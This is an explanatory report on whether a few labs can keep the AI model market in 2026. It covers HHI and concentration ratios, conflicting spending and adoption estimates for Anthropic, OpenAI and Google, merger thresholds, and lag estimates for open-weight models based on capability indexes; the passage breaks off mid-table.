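# Whether a few firms can keep the AI market: concentration and the lag between frontier labs

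## What would count as a stable duopoly or triopoly in AI?

General-purpose AI models can write, answer questions, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. A few companies develop the most capable models and receive most of the money that customers spend on them. A larger group of companies, many of them Chinese, offers models that can do what the best ones did some months earlier, often at a much lower price. Competition authorities closely watch markets with few sellers because they may be able to raise prices or let quality slip. People disagree about whether AI will remain such a market, partly because they mean different things by "market", "concentration" and "stability".

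### Models, and what lies above and below them

A chatbot's answer depends on a chain of industries. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) divides this chain into five layers. The bottom layer is chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most models, in 2023. The next layer is cloud computing, where companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google put those chips into data centres and rent out the computing power. Training data is another layer. The models are built above these, and the top layer is the applications that people and businesses use, from chatbots to legal research tools.

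The argument over duopoly and triopoly is about AI models and the products their developers build on them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, treat this market separately from chips, cloud and electricity on the grounds that those markets mostly predate the AI boom and have changed less. They concede that this leaves out what a company gains by operating in several of these markets at once. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into its own consumer products. A rival that must rent its computing is in a weaker position even if its model is just as good.

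The distinction between a model and a product matters too. A business can call a model from its own software through an interface called an API, paying by the token (a small unit of text), or it can buy a finished product built on a model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack* (2026), argue that models are close to interchangeable and that products are not, for technical, contractual and behavioural reasons. If they are right, a firm could lose its lead in models and still keep its customers. It could also sell an excellent model through an API while other companies build the lucrative products that use it. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes the labs moving into applications to avoid that outcome, which puts them in competition with their own buyers. Claude Code,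 for instance, competed with Cursor, a programming tool that ran largely on Anthropic's models.

### The firms

Nearly every list of leading AI companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. Google makes the Gemini models through its laboratory, Google DeepMind. The lists differ on which other companies to include. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in the field for its Llama models, and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Goldstein and Salib count three companies at the top, "maybe three and a half", with xAI as the doubtful case. Brookings excludes both Meta and xAI from the leading group.

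Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek became widely known for models that nearly matched American ones at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes the GLM series, and the retail group Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Most of the firms in this market are young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and DeepMind in 2010, but *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the founding of Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot between 2021 and 2023, so one of today's leaders did not exist six years ago.

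A frontier lab is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. A follower is a developer whose best model matches what the leader had some months earlier. The three leaders sell mainly closed models, which customers can use only through a service run by the developer or a partner. The Chinese developers mostly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run. This makes market shares harder to measure, because people can use a downloaded model heavily without paying its developer.

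### Counting sellers

Two sellers dominate a duopoly, three a triopoly and a few an oligopoly. Other sellers may exist in all of these markets, so long as they stay small. Economists have two common ways of putting a number on the dominance. The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of all the firms' shares in percent:

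HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives extra weight to large firms. The index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a market with only one firm. Three hypothetical markets illustrate the measures.

| Market shares (%) | Two-firm ratio | Three-firm ratio | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 100% | 100% | 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 | 2 |
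| 50 / 30 / 20 | 80% | 100% | 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800 | 2.6 |
| Ten firms with 10 each | 20% | 30% | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 |

The last column is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes this reading from older work on the index. The three-firm ratio is 100% for both the duopoly and the triopoly, so it can't distinguish them, whereas the HHI can. But the HHI can also mislead. A market in which one firm has 60%, two have 10% each and twenty have 1% each scores 3,820, almost the same as 50/30/20, but it isn't a triopoly. Recognising a triopoly therefore requires both measures, and preferably the list of shares.

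American antitrust agencies consider a market moderately concentrated if its HHI is between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so every market with five or fewer sellers is highly concentrated. The agencies use the threshold to screen mergers, and it is legal for a firm to operate in a market above it. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the firms with 30% and 20% in the triopoly above merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200, to 5,000, the same as an even duopoly. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to Federal Trade Commission staff,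 chairman Ferguson (2025) confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

Concentration on this scale varies widely across the layers of the industry. Akimitsu puts cloud computing at 1,410, the fast memory that sits beside AI chips at 4,174 and advanced chip packaging at 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips are at the ceiling of 10,000 because only one company, ASML, makes them. Models are lowest, at about 1,150, but that figure covers only use on one routing service, OpenRouter. Brookings, by contrast, cites an estimate that three firms take almost 90% of enterprise spending. Businesses that pay for a closed model under a company-wide contract may hardly be in the same market as programmers who send requests to whichever open-weight model is cheapest.

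Even a well-defined market with a high HHI can be competitive. Akimitsu notes from the economic literature that concentration may rise because efficient firms win customers, so a high HHI alone is weak evidence that sellers can overcharge. The guidelines also let the agencies count significant competitors instead of using the HHI when those firms have much larger shares than their other rivals or when shares are hard to measure. The OECD reports that data on shares in the model market are difficult to obtain. Counting three leaders in AI is therefore a reasonable way to measure concentration, provided the fourth firm's share is far below the third's.

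### Three meanings of "stable"

A triopoly might count as stable if the same firms stay on top, if the number of leaders stays small even if the firms change, or if the leaders keep earning profits. These conditions are easy to confuse because a market like Coca-Cola's seems to meet all three, but any one can hold without the others.

Suppose firms A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market. Five years later, D has 50%, E has 30% and A has 20%, while B and C have closed. The HHI is 3,800 in both years and customers have three sellers to choose from each time, even though investors in B have lost everything.

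A, B and C could instead keep their shares throughout but have to spend all they earn on training their next models, because customers desert any firm that falls behind. The firms and their number would stay the same, but none would make a profit. Or the market could grow to $400 billion, with ten new firms selling $30 billion each, while A, B and C sell as much as before at the same margins. Their profits would be unchanged, even though the market's HHI would have fallen to 800.

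Davies and Geroski (1997), in *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares*, found the same pattern in older industries. They followed more than 200 leading British firms from 1979 to 1986, and concentration usually stayed fairly steady even as the firms' shares changed a good deal. A steady HHI is therefore poor evidence that individual firms are secure. Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, used 23 years of data on 45 Japanese industries to compare how long leaders lasted with the predictions of a benchmark model in which a firm's prospects depend on its present position and not on its history. The benchmark is necessary because a firm with a large share will stay in the lead for a while even if shares change only by chance. In at least some of the industries, leaders lasted longer than the benchmark predicted,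 which suggests that they had some further advantage.

Both studies cover far longer periods than the market for AI models has existed, so nobody can yet run Sutton's test on it. A more modest standard would be that the leading firms survive several generations of models, including some in which a rival has the best one. The past few years offer a partial example. Brookings describes Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in enterprise sales, with Google growing fast in third place, while the same three firms kept most of the market.

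Profits are even harder to infer from the number of firms. Commercial aviation has had large, familiar companies for decades, yet Narayanan and Kapur put its typical net margin at 2 to 4%, often less than the cost of the capital invested. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he expected AI to settle at "three, maybe four" companies, as cloud computing has, because entry takes so much money and skill. He argued that competition among so few firms does not push margins to zero. Patel replied that three leading firms already existed and were not making a profit. Amodei answered that each model earns back its cost and that the losses come from spending far more on the next one, a pattern he expects to end when that spending levels off. Anthropic has since had a profitable quarter, but Narayanan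 and Kapur do not treat it as a sign of how the mature industry will look.

### Months behind and points behind

Two quantities describe how far a follower is behind the leader. The lag, which is also the leader's lead, is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level of capability. The capability gap is the difference between the two firms' scores at one moment.

Suppose the leader's score on a test rises by 10 points every six months, from 100 in January to 110 in July, and a follower reaches 100 in July. The lag is six months and the gap in July is 10 points. If the leader speeds up to 20 points every six months and the follower still reaches each score six months late, the gap doubles but the lag stays the same. When progress is steady, the gap equals the leader's rate of progress multiplied by the lag. The lag can therefore grow while the gap shrinks. If the leader slows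 to 5 points every six months and the gap falls from 10 points to 8, the follower is now almost ten months behind.

Customers choosing a model today care mostly about the gap, or how much worse the cheaper model is. The lag matters more for the leader's finances, because it limits how long the leader can earn money from a new model before a competitor matches it.

A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, represent a developer's capabilities as a set of scores, one per field, and separate the overall level from the profile, meaning the proportions between the scores. They compare profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. A model that scores 80 in coding and 40 in mathematics has the same profile as one that scores 40 and 20, though it is twice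 as strong. A model that scores 40 in coding and 80 in mathematics has the same overall level as the first, but the cosine similarity between them is 0.8. In data from LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, they find that the top of the ranking has become more crowded while developers have kept distinct strengths. A follower that is close on average may therefore still be far behind in the field a customer pays for.

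### The puzzle

Measured lags run to months, which appears to make the leaders easy to replace. Goldstein and Salib write that training the best model is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. Their example is DeepSeek's v3, which caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They expect this to continue indefinitely. Capability follows a power law in computing, so each further step at the top takes a multiple of the computing used for the last one, while better training methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level. Buyers seem to be acting accordingly. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, 2026) reports that several business leaders said their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch.

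The OECD finds similar turnover in what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance on sale at each price. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a place on it lasts only a few months. However, a cheap model of middling ability can be on the frontier, so this turnover is weaker evidence of who leads in capability than of how many firms now offer good value.

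But the OECD calls the same market "highly oligopolistic", and firms outside the leading three have a small share of business spending. Some legal scholars even see a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several can. According to Goldstein and Salib, who dispute this view, these scholars reason that training is very expensive but answering one more question costs very little, just as a railway can cheaply carry one more passenger. Amodei's comparison with cloud computing is a milder version of this argument.

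High costs of this sort can explain why few companies reach the frontier, but not why customers pay for frontier models when one that would have led the field six months ago is much cheaper. A market of two or three firms depends on customers continuing to pay for frontier models.

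## How concentrated is the market at the end of 2026?

Three firms receive about 95% of what businesses pay to use AI models through APIs, according to one estimate. The industry is as fragmented as a market of twenty equal-sized developers, according to another calculation. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the first measures spending and the second counts models. Other measurements count customers, or the platforms on which companies build their own software. Some of these measurements come from investors in the companies being ranked.

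### Business spending on models

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) is the latest of a venture capital firm's yearly reports on what businesses spend on AI. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its website congratulates the company on its stock market listing. It estimates that Anthropic received 55% of business spending on model APIs in 2026, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Leaving out all smaller firms, the HHI for the two years is:

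2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The smaller firms hardly change the result. They had 12% of spending in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Even if a single firm held that whole share, it would add only 144 points in 2025 and 25 in 2026. The market was as concentrated as one with about 3.5 equal firms in 2025 and about 2.5 in 2026.

The three-firm ratio rose only from 88% to 95%, but the combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from 67% to 86%, while Google lost over half of its share. Google is now closer in size to the firms below it than to OpenAI. On Menlo's figures, measured by spending, the API market went from a triopoly to close to a duopoly in one year, without any merger among the three.

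Menlo estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on using AI, including finished products, computing and other services but excluding model training, up from $33 billion in 2025. Frontier labs' share of this spending rose from 50% to 69%. Other firms lost share, but the amount they received more than tripled to about $55 billion. The labs gained most in programming tools. Sales of their coding products, such as Claude Code, rose from $1 billion to $24 billion, while the rest of that market grew to $10 billion. These figures imply that the labs' share of coding tools rose from under a quarter to about 70%.

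Nine months before Menlo's report, another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had published a different ranking. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) presented a survey of 100 senior executives by the firm, which has invested in OpenAI. OpenAI had about 56% of these companies' spending on models. Its models were in production, meaning used for real work and not just tests, at 78% of the companies, compared with 44% for Anthropic's.

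Each investor therefore found that the company it had backed was in the lead. This is a reason for suspicion, but differences between the samples explain much of the disagreement. The a16z survey covered companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and excluded startups that make AI coding tools. A research vendor picked the executives from its own database rather than at random, so the sample may favour companies that are ahead in adopting AI. Wang and colleagues disclose all of this, along with their firm's stake in OpenAI. They also cite a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies from the data provider Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic.

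Leaving out startups matters because spending on AI is extremely uneven. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A survey of large, established companies can therefore be accurate about those companies and still miss most of the spending on AI.

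The two investors name different leaders, but the market is concentrated by either account. The leader's 56% share among a16z's respondents adds 56² = 3,136 points to the HHI by itself, so that index was also far above the American threshold of 1,800, however the other suppliers divided the rest.

### The labs' own revenue

Revenue is a useful check on both surveys, especially since Anthropic had to disclose its results to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (Pejic, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, 2026). Anthropic thus took 63% of the two companies' combined third-quarter revenue.

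Run rates from the summer, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year, show nearly the same split between Anthropic and OpenAI as Menlo's API figures. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter article for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic at a reported $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI at over $40 billion in August. Anthropic therefore has about 62% of the two labs' combined run rate, compared with 64% in Menlo's figures (55 of the two labs' 86 percentage points).

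This agreement makes it less likely that Menlo exaggerated Anthropic's lead. Total revenue includes consumer subscriptions, where OpenAI is stronger, so a split of business revenue alone would probably favour Anthropic even more. The check is weaker if Menlo adjusted its estimates to fit the labs' reported revenue. Wang and colleagues say they compared their survey with public revenue estimates.

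Revenue figures also make the a16z result easier to believe for its date. You and Bye put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, when the two labs together had $30 billion. OpenAI had about 70% of the pair's revenue just before a16z published its survey in January and less than 40% seven months later, so the survey's ranking was out of date by the summer. The balance may have steadied since. Pejic puts both companies' growth at about 50% per quarter, which would leave their relative sizes unchanged. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's growth had slowed and that it was again making an operating loss.

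The picture is less concentrated if the market includes everything that people buy under the name of generative AI. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that this whole market was approaching $200 billion a year. Anthropic's share of it would be about 32.5% and OpenAI's 20%, which gives:

32.5² + 20² ≈ 1,056 + 400 = 1,456

The other firms together would have to add 344 points to bring the index to 1,800. One firm with 18.5% of the market, or $37 billion a year, would add that many by itself. Google or Microsoft might have that much AI revenue, but both sell AI inside other products, so an outsider can't easily tell. The estimate may also count some money twice, once when a customer pays an application company and again when that company pays a lab for its model.

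### Counting customers

The business subscription data come from Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software. Kharazian, its lead economist, uses card and bill payments to count how many of Ramp's customers pay each AI company. According to *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026), the sample has more than 70,000 American organisations, many of them in technology. It leaves out free tools, employees' personal accounts and large corporations that use other expense systems.

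In October 2026, 56.8% of these businesses paid for some AI product. Of all these businesses, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok. Anthropic had first moved ahead of OpenAI in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*.

It would be a mistake to square these percentages and call the result an HHI. They are adoption rates, and one business can count towards several of them. The smallest possible overlap between the two leaders follows from the totals:

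44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6

At least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of those that pay for any AI, must therefore pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian put the overlap at 16% early in the year and 8% a year before that. Economists call buying from several suppliers at once multihoming. When it is this common, a lab can lose much of its revenue to its rival without losing any customers.

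Adoption rates also give a small customer the same weight as a huge one. Among the 1% of Ramp's businesses that spend the most on AI, the median firm pays $10,200 per employee per month, compared with a median of $16.32 across all firms. Anthropic's lead of four percentage points in customers therefore doesn't show whether it leads in revenue, or by how much.

Ramp's figures suggest that two firms lead the market, which Kharazian calls a two-way race. He expects SpaceXAI to make it a three-way race soon, because the company gained 2.2 percentage points in October alone. That is rapid growth, but one month of new subscriptions is weak evidence of how much those customers will spend.

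An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as reading a file, calling another program and deciding what to do next. Companies that use many agents need a platform to coordinate them and control what each one may access. The technology publication VentureBeat asked businesses which platform was their main one. Of the 162 that named one in August, 53 (33%) chose OpenAI's, 39 (24%) Google's and 18 (11%) Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

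The other third chose other suppliers. If none of them had more than Anthropic's 18 businesses, the HHI is between about 1,770 and 2,120, which is close to the American threshold and about half the figure for API spending. Anthropic is the clear leader in spending but a distant third here. Of the 45 companies that had its platform somewhere in their systems, only 17 made it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that had OpenAI's.

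The survey is weak evidence for any particular ranking. Its 162 respondents volunteered, and most came from mid-sized companies outside technology. Even in a random sample of that size, a share of 33% would have a margin of error of about seven points. Microsoft led the survey in April and May, Anthropic in June and Microsoft again in July. Marshall attributes these changes to differences in who answered, and presents the August figures as a snapshot. The safest inference is that at least four firms have a serious position in agent platforms, which makes this segment neither a duopoly nor a triopoly.

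Applications are more mixed still. In a16z's survey of large companies, Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft led in both chat assistants and, through GitHub Copilot, programming tools. 65% of the companies preferred to buy from established suppliers where they could, because of trust, simpler purchasing and a better fit with existing systems. Menlo, by contrast, attributes 96% of spending on coding tools to firms founded around AI. The figures probably differ partly because a16z excluded coding startups and partly because the labs grew rapidly in the months between the two reports. Like a16z, Menlo finds established software companies ahead in other categories, with 91% of spending on AI for IT departments and 68% in human resources. An overall concentration figure for applications would mean little, since a company can't replace its programming assistant with a recruitment tool.

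OpenAI has the strongest position among consumers. Pejic describes ChatGPT as still dominant, with a lead that is shrinking quickly. Google is well placed to take users from it because it can put Gemini in front of people through its search engine and smartphones. Consumer shares depend heavily on what one counts. Many people use chatbots without paying, so a firm's share of users can be much larger than its share of revenue. It is also debatable whether someone who reads an AI-written answer above Google's search results is a Gemini user. If so, Google's share is very large, although few of these people chose its model over another. If only people who deliberately open a chatbot count, the consumer market seems to have one large firm, OpenAI, with Google as its main challenger, and is less evenly divided than a typical triopoly.

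### How the index can be 490 or 4,070

Two academic papers from 2026 seem to contradict Menlo's figures. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the HHI of the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% over those three years, and DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to intervene.

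Du had no data on how much customers bought from each firm and had to estimate market shares from proxies. The 13% share for DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with Menlo's estimate that all open-weight models together receive 4% of spending. The fall in concentration is more credible than its exact level, because OpenAI had few serious competitors at the beginning of 2023. Du's series ends in the first quarter of 2026, and most of the growth that put Anthropic far ahead in revenue came during and after that quarter. Concentration could well have fallen while OpenAI was losing its early dominance and then risen as Anthropic's lead grew.

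Akimitsu calculates two concentration indexes for models. The higher one, 1,149, is based on use on OpenRouter, where the largest provider had 19% in July 2026 and no other reached 16%. The lower one, about 490, is based on each developer's share of the notable models released in 2025. A market of about twenty equal developers would have the same index.

The second index counts models rather than sales. It covers 164 models from a single year, far more than the few at the highest level of capability. A developer that gives away three models counts for three times as much as one that earns billions of dollars from a single model. The index is a reasonable measure of how many organisations can build a good model, but not of how many suppliers customers would pay.

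The result also depends on what counts as a single seller. Chinese organisations released 48% of those 164 models and American ones 41%. Grouping the models by country gives an HHI of about 4,000, eight times the figure by developer. A government worried about depending on foreign technology might prefer this version, but it would mislead a customer, because Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with each other even though both are Chinese.

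Prices explain why usage and spending diverge. Suppose one lab processes 20 million tokens at $5 per million, and eight cheaper suppliers process 10 million each at $0.25 per million. Measured in tokens, the lab has 20% of the market and the others 10% each:

20² + 8 × 10² = 400 + 800 = 1,200

In money, the lab earns $100 and each of the others $2.50. The lab's share is now 83.3% and each of the others has about 2.1%:

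83.3² + 8 × 2.1² ≈ 6,980

Both calculations describe the same firms and customers. OpenRouter's usage data resemble the first, and Menlo's spending data resemble the second. Usage is the better unit for measuring how many workable alternatives people have found, and spending is better for measuring which firms receive the money to train the next model.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Marshall notes that they are mainly developers and individual users, and that more than half are outside the United States. Large companies often buy models on negotiated contracts or through a cloud provider instead. Even when converted to spending, OpenRouter's data can differ from other sources. In the week of 7 September, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024, although Anthropic's total revenue that quarter was 70% higher than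 OpenAI's.

### What the merger thresholds imply

Du describes an HHI of 2,086 as "moderately concentrated", which was correct under American agencies' 2010 guidelines. Under those guidelines, the agencies presumed a merger illegal if it left the HHI above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 points; the 2023 guidelines lowered these thresholds to 1,800 and 100 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 guidelines still shape the agencies' reviews, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). By this standard, every value that Du reports from 2023 to 2026 indicates a highly concentrated market.

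If one of the labs wanted to buy a competitor, the choice of market could therefore determine whether the agencies presumed harm. In a market for business API spending with Menlo's shares, an acquisition by Anthropic of a firm with only 1% would add 2 × 55 × 1 = 110 points to the HHI, which is enough for the agencies to presume harm. The purchase would also meet the guidelines' other test for presuming harm, which is that the merged firm would have more than 30% of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points. On OpenRouter, a merger of two providers with 10% each would add 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points to the HHI of 1,149. Neither presumption would apply, because the total of 1,349 would be well below 1,800 and the merged firm's share of 20% would be below 30%. Before applying these rules, the agencies would have to decide whether a business that now pays for Claude would switch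 to a cheap open-weight model if Anthropic raised its price.

The table compares the measurements. Its last column gives the market structure each one most resembles, based on both the shares and the index.

| Unit and date | Source | Largest shares | HHI | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs, 2026 | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,067 to 4,092 | Duopoly |
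| Large companies' spending on models, January 2026 | Wang and colleagues | OpenAI about 56% | Above 3,136 | Triopoly with a clear leader |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 | Marshall | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | About 1,770 to 2,120 | Neither |
| Estimated shares of model services, early 2026 | Du | OpenAI 34%, top four firms 81% | 2,086 | Oligopoly of at least four |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Akimitsu | Largest provider 19% | 1,149 | Neither |
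| Notable models released, 2025 | Akimitsu | No large share | About 490 | Neither |

### Whether Google makes it three

Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead in API spending. Google is the main candidate for a third leader in business AI as a whole, but its sales are the hardest to measure. Pejic argues that API figures understate them because Google includes much of its AI in its Workspace office software and in Google Cloud. Google also has more to offer businesses that want to run models on their own premises, and those sales don't appear in the API figures either.

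The size of the correction is unknown, but we can calculate how large it would have to be for Google to draw level with OpenAI. For every $100 of API spending in Menlo's data, OpenAI receives $31 and Google $9, so Google would have to sell another $22 of AI through its bundles. The total would then be $122, with 45% going to Anthropic and 25% each to OpenAI and Google. The HHI would fall to about 3,300, and the market would plainly be a triopoly.

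That calculation favours Google because it adds sales outside the API for only one of the three firms. A consistent count would also include the subscriptions that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to businesses. Bundled sales are also hard to count. If a company pays $20 a month per employee for email, documents and Gemini together, its spending on AI could be anything from nothing to $20. Google could assign part of that price to Gemini, but this would not show whether the company would have paid for Gemini separately.

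Usage data give some support to treating Google as a third leader. It came second in VentureBeat's survey of agent platforms, and Wang and colleagues found it strong across a wide range of tasks except programming. They also found that 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three model families. Businesses spend the most on programming, which helps explain why Google receives only 9% of API spending despite being present in so many companies.

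Pejic goes further and expects OpenAI to drop out, leaving a duopoly of Anthropic and Google. This is a forecast about which companies can raise enough capital. At the end of 2026, OpenAI still has the leading consumer product and more than three times Google's share of API spending.

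## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

The best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on which tests evaluators use and how they convert scores into months. The leading closed labs are much closer together. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were level, and Google was at most a few months behind them.

### One scale for every model

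A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because the newest models soon solve nearly all of it while older ones solve almost none. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which addresses this problem by combining nearly 40 benchmarks. Its method comes from item response theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate both how able pupils are and how hard the questions are from one set of exam results. The ECI uses models' benchmark results in the same way to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is.

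The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the three quantities involved. Each model has a capability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a. In the usual form of such models:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and its slope sets how fast scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 would score 50% and a model at 158 would score 83%. With a slope of 0.05, the stronger model would score only 60%. An 8-point gap in capability can therefore be obvious on one benchmark and hard to notice on another.

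Epoch AI fits all these quantities together so that the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

A model's score can change after its release as new results arrive. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 rose from about 144 points in October 2025 to 147 in May 2026, while GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gap between them halved. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Comparing scores published in different years is therefore risky.

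### From a score to a date

A follower's lag is the time between a leader first reaching a score and the follower matching it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in the May data. GPT-5 had fallen just short of that score in August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to exceed it, with 153.5 on 18 November, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind.

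But the lag at a score of exactly 150 was more than eight months, because GPT-5 reached that level on 7 August and no open-weight model in the data did so before Kimi K2.6. Both answers are right because leaders advance in jumps. When a follower overtakes an old leader, more time has passed since that leader's release than since a better model replaced it.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. If nothing better than Kimi K2.6 had appeared by 28 May, its five-month lag would have grown to more than six months. Epoch AI accounts for this by averaging the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

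The researchers counted an open-weight model as having caught up once an old leader was "not significantly better". To check this, they drew benchmark results at random from their data, refitted the index and repeated this many times. The open-weight model passed if it beat the old leader in at least 5% of these trials. A model can pass this test even if it is probably still the weaker one. When the researchers instead required its best-estimate score to be higher than the old leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

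### Turning points into months

The average capability gap over the same five months was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Dividing a gap by the leaders' rate of progress gives an approximate lag, but the estimate is very sensitive to that rate.

| Leaders' rate of progress | Points per month | Lag for a gap of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 1.17 | 6.9 months |
| 15 points a year | 1.25 | 6.4 months |
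| 24 points a year | 2 | 4 months |

The first row is the trend that Epoch AI measured after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. The much faster rate in the last row is the one implied by a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from the lenient test for catching up used to measure that lag. The stricter test gives a lag of six months and an implied rate of 8 / 6 = 1.33 points per month, close to the long-run trend.

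Two points per month may nevertheless be the better figure for late 2026. The highest score in the May data was 159, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. By late November the top score was about 174, a rise of about 15 points in seven months, or slightly over 2 per month. Revisions to the index may account for part of the rise.

### Estimates for open-weight models

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. It covered almost three years, from January 2023, whereas the May estimate covered only five months, so the change from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's newer estimates cover single fields and show longer lags. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September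 2026) and six to seven months for cybersecurity (October 2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, also estimates the lag, by comparing Chinese models with American ones. This is almost the same as comparing open models with closed ones, since the best open-weight models are now Chinese, but a few strong Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, at roughly the level of GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of about two months.

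CAISI also uses item response theory, but it treats individual tasks as the questions and weights five fields equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

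The size of the difference varied enormously between tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
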